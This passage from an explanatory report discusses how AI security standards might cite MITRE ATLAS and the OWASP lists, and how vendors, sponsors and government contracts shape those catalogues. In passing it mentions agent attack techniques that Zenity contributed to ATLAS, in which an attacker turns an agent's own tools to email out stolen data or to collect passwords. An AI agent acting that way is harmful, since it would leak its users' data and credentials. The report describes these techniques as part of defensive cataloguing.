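A standards committee could write a stable requirement and leave the details to a list that changes more often. For example, a standard might require operators to test their agents against the techniques in ATLAS. The committee must then choose between a dated reference, which means one specific version, and an undated one, which means whichever version is current.

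An undated reference keeps the tests up to date but lets MITRE change what the standard requires. A new ATLAS release could put the shop out of compliance overnight, without any vote by the national bodies that approved the standard. This matters more when the standard has legal force. If the EU accepts conformity with a standard as evidence that a product is lawful, an undated reference would give MITRE, a US research company, some control over that evidence. US federal regulations avoid the problem by limiting a reference to the edition the government approved, so later revisions don't count until an agency adopts them.

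A dated reference is legally safer but soon goes out of date. With monthly ATLAS releases, a standard that named a version a year before publication would be about 12 versions behind when it was published.

In EN 304 223, ETSI avoids the legal difficulty by citing OWASP's AI Exchange and ATLAS only as informative references, but this means organisations can comply with the standard without following either one.

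A committee could instead write a standard that requires each company to choose a public catalogue, record the version, review new releases every six months and explain in writing why it left out any entry. An auditor could check these steps without the standard naming any threats. A company could still choose the shortest catalogue or give weak reasons for leaving entries out, so the committee would need rules on which catalogues are acceptable, and it would have to keep those rules up to date too.

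Private contracts have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the shop's supplier promises to test against "the OWASP Top 10" and the contract doesn't specify which list and year, the two sides could later interpret it as covering different risks, and both interpretations would fit the wording.

### Who pays, and who decides?

Much of the recent growth of ATLAS came from CTID's Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to it. These include CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, which sell security products, as well as five banks and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. Wallsten and Oh Lam's index of the answers to NIST's public call contained no hospitals, so the project reached a kind of user that the public call apparently didn't.

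ATT&CK has had an advisory council since February 2026. MITRE (2026) calls it independent, though two of its 12 members are MITRE's chief technology officer and the head of ATT&CK. Six work for companies that sell security products or services, including Google and CrowdStrike. The others come from JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, CISA and Purdue University. The council advises on content and quality standards but has no authority over ATT&CK.

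OWASP's AI project has commercial sponsors. In September 2026, OWASP named F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new silver sponsors. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. OWASP also publishes a directory of AI security products. SC Media produced its article on the 2026 list in partnership with OWASP.

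This could be a problem with Zenity, which sells security for agents and also helps write ATLAS's agent techniques. Zenity describes one from 2025, in which an attacker uses an agent's own tools to send stolen data out, for example by email. It contributed more techniques in early 2026, including one on collecting passwords through an agent's tools. Its co-founder Michael Bargury says in OWASP's announcement that the high rank of Excessive Agency "tells enterprises where to start", and companies that start there may well need a product like Zenity's.

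None of this shows that a sponsor bought an entry or that Zenity's techniques are exaggerated. Vendors' involvement is more likely to affect which failures get catalogued, because a vendor has little reason to spend staff time on a failure that no product addresses. MITRE could test for bias by publishing who proposed each technique and comparing how often techniques from vendors and from others appear in real incidents. If vendors' techniques appeared much less often, readers would have a reason to discount them.

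There is also a strong case for letting vendors take part. The shop sees only its own refunds, while a security company may see attacks on hundreds of customers and can pay people to write them up. ATLAS had techniques for agents in September 2025, three months before OWASP published its agentic Top 10. Publishing a technique, rather than keeping it in one company's private database, lets competitors build defences against it and researchers challenge it.

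Relying on public money also carries risks. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the board of CVE, the register of individual vulnerabilities, that its US government contract would expire the next day. The contract also supported CWE. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and several board members announced a non-profit foundation so that the register would no longer depend on a single government. The shutdown did not happen, and after the extension ran out MITRE was still maintaining CWE and released version 5.0.

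OWASP is less exposed to the loss of one funder because it has several, which all have something to sell. Open licences also give some protection. Respan notes that anyone may copy and adapt the 2026 language-model list if they credit OWASP and share the result on the same terms, so other volunteers could continue it if the project ran out of money. But they would have to agree on who assigns the numbers, because if two groups continued the list separately, LLM07:2027 could refer to two different risks.
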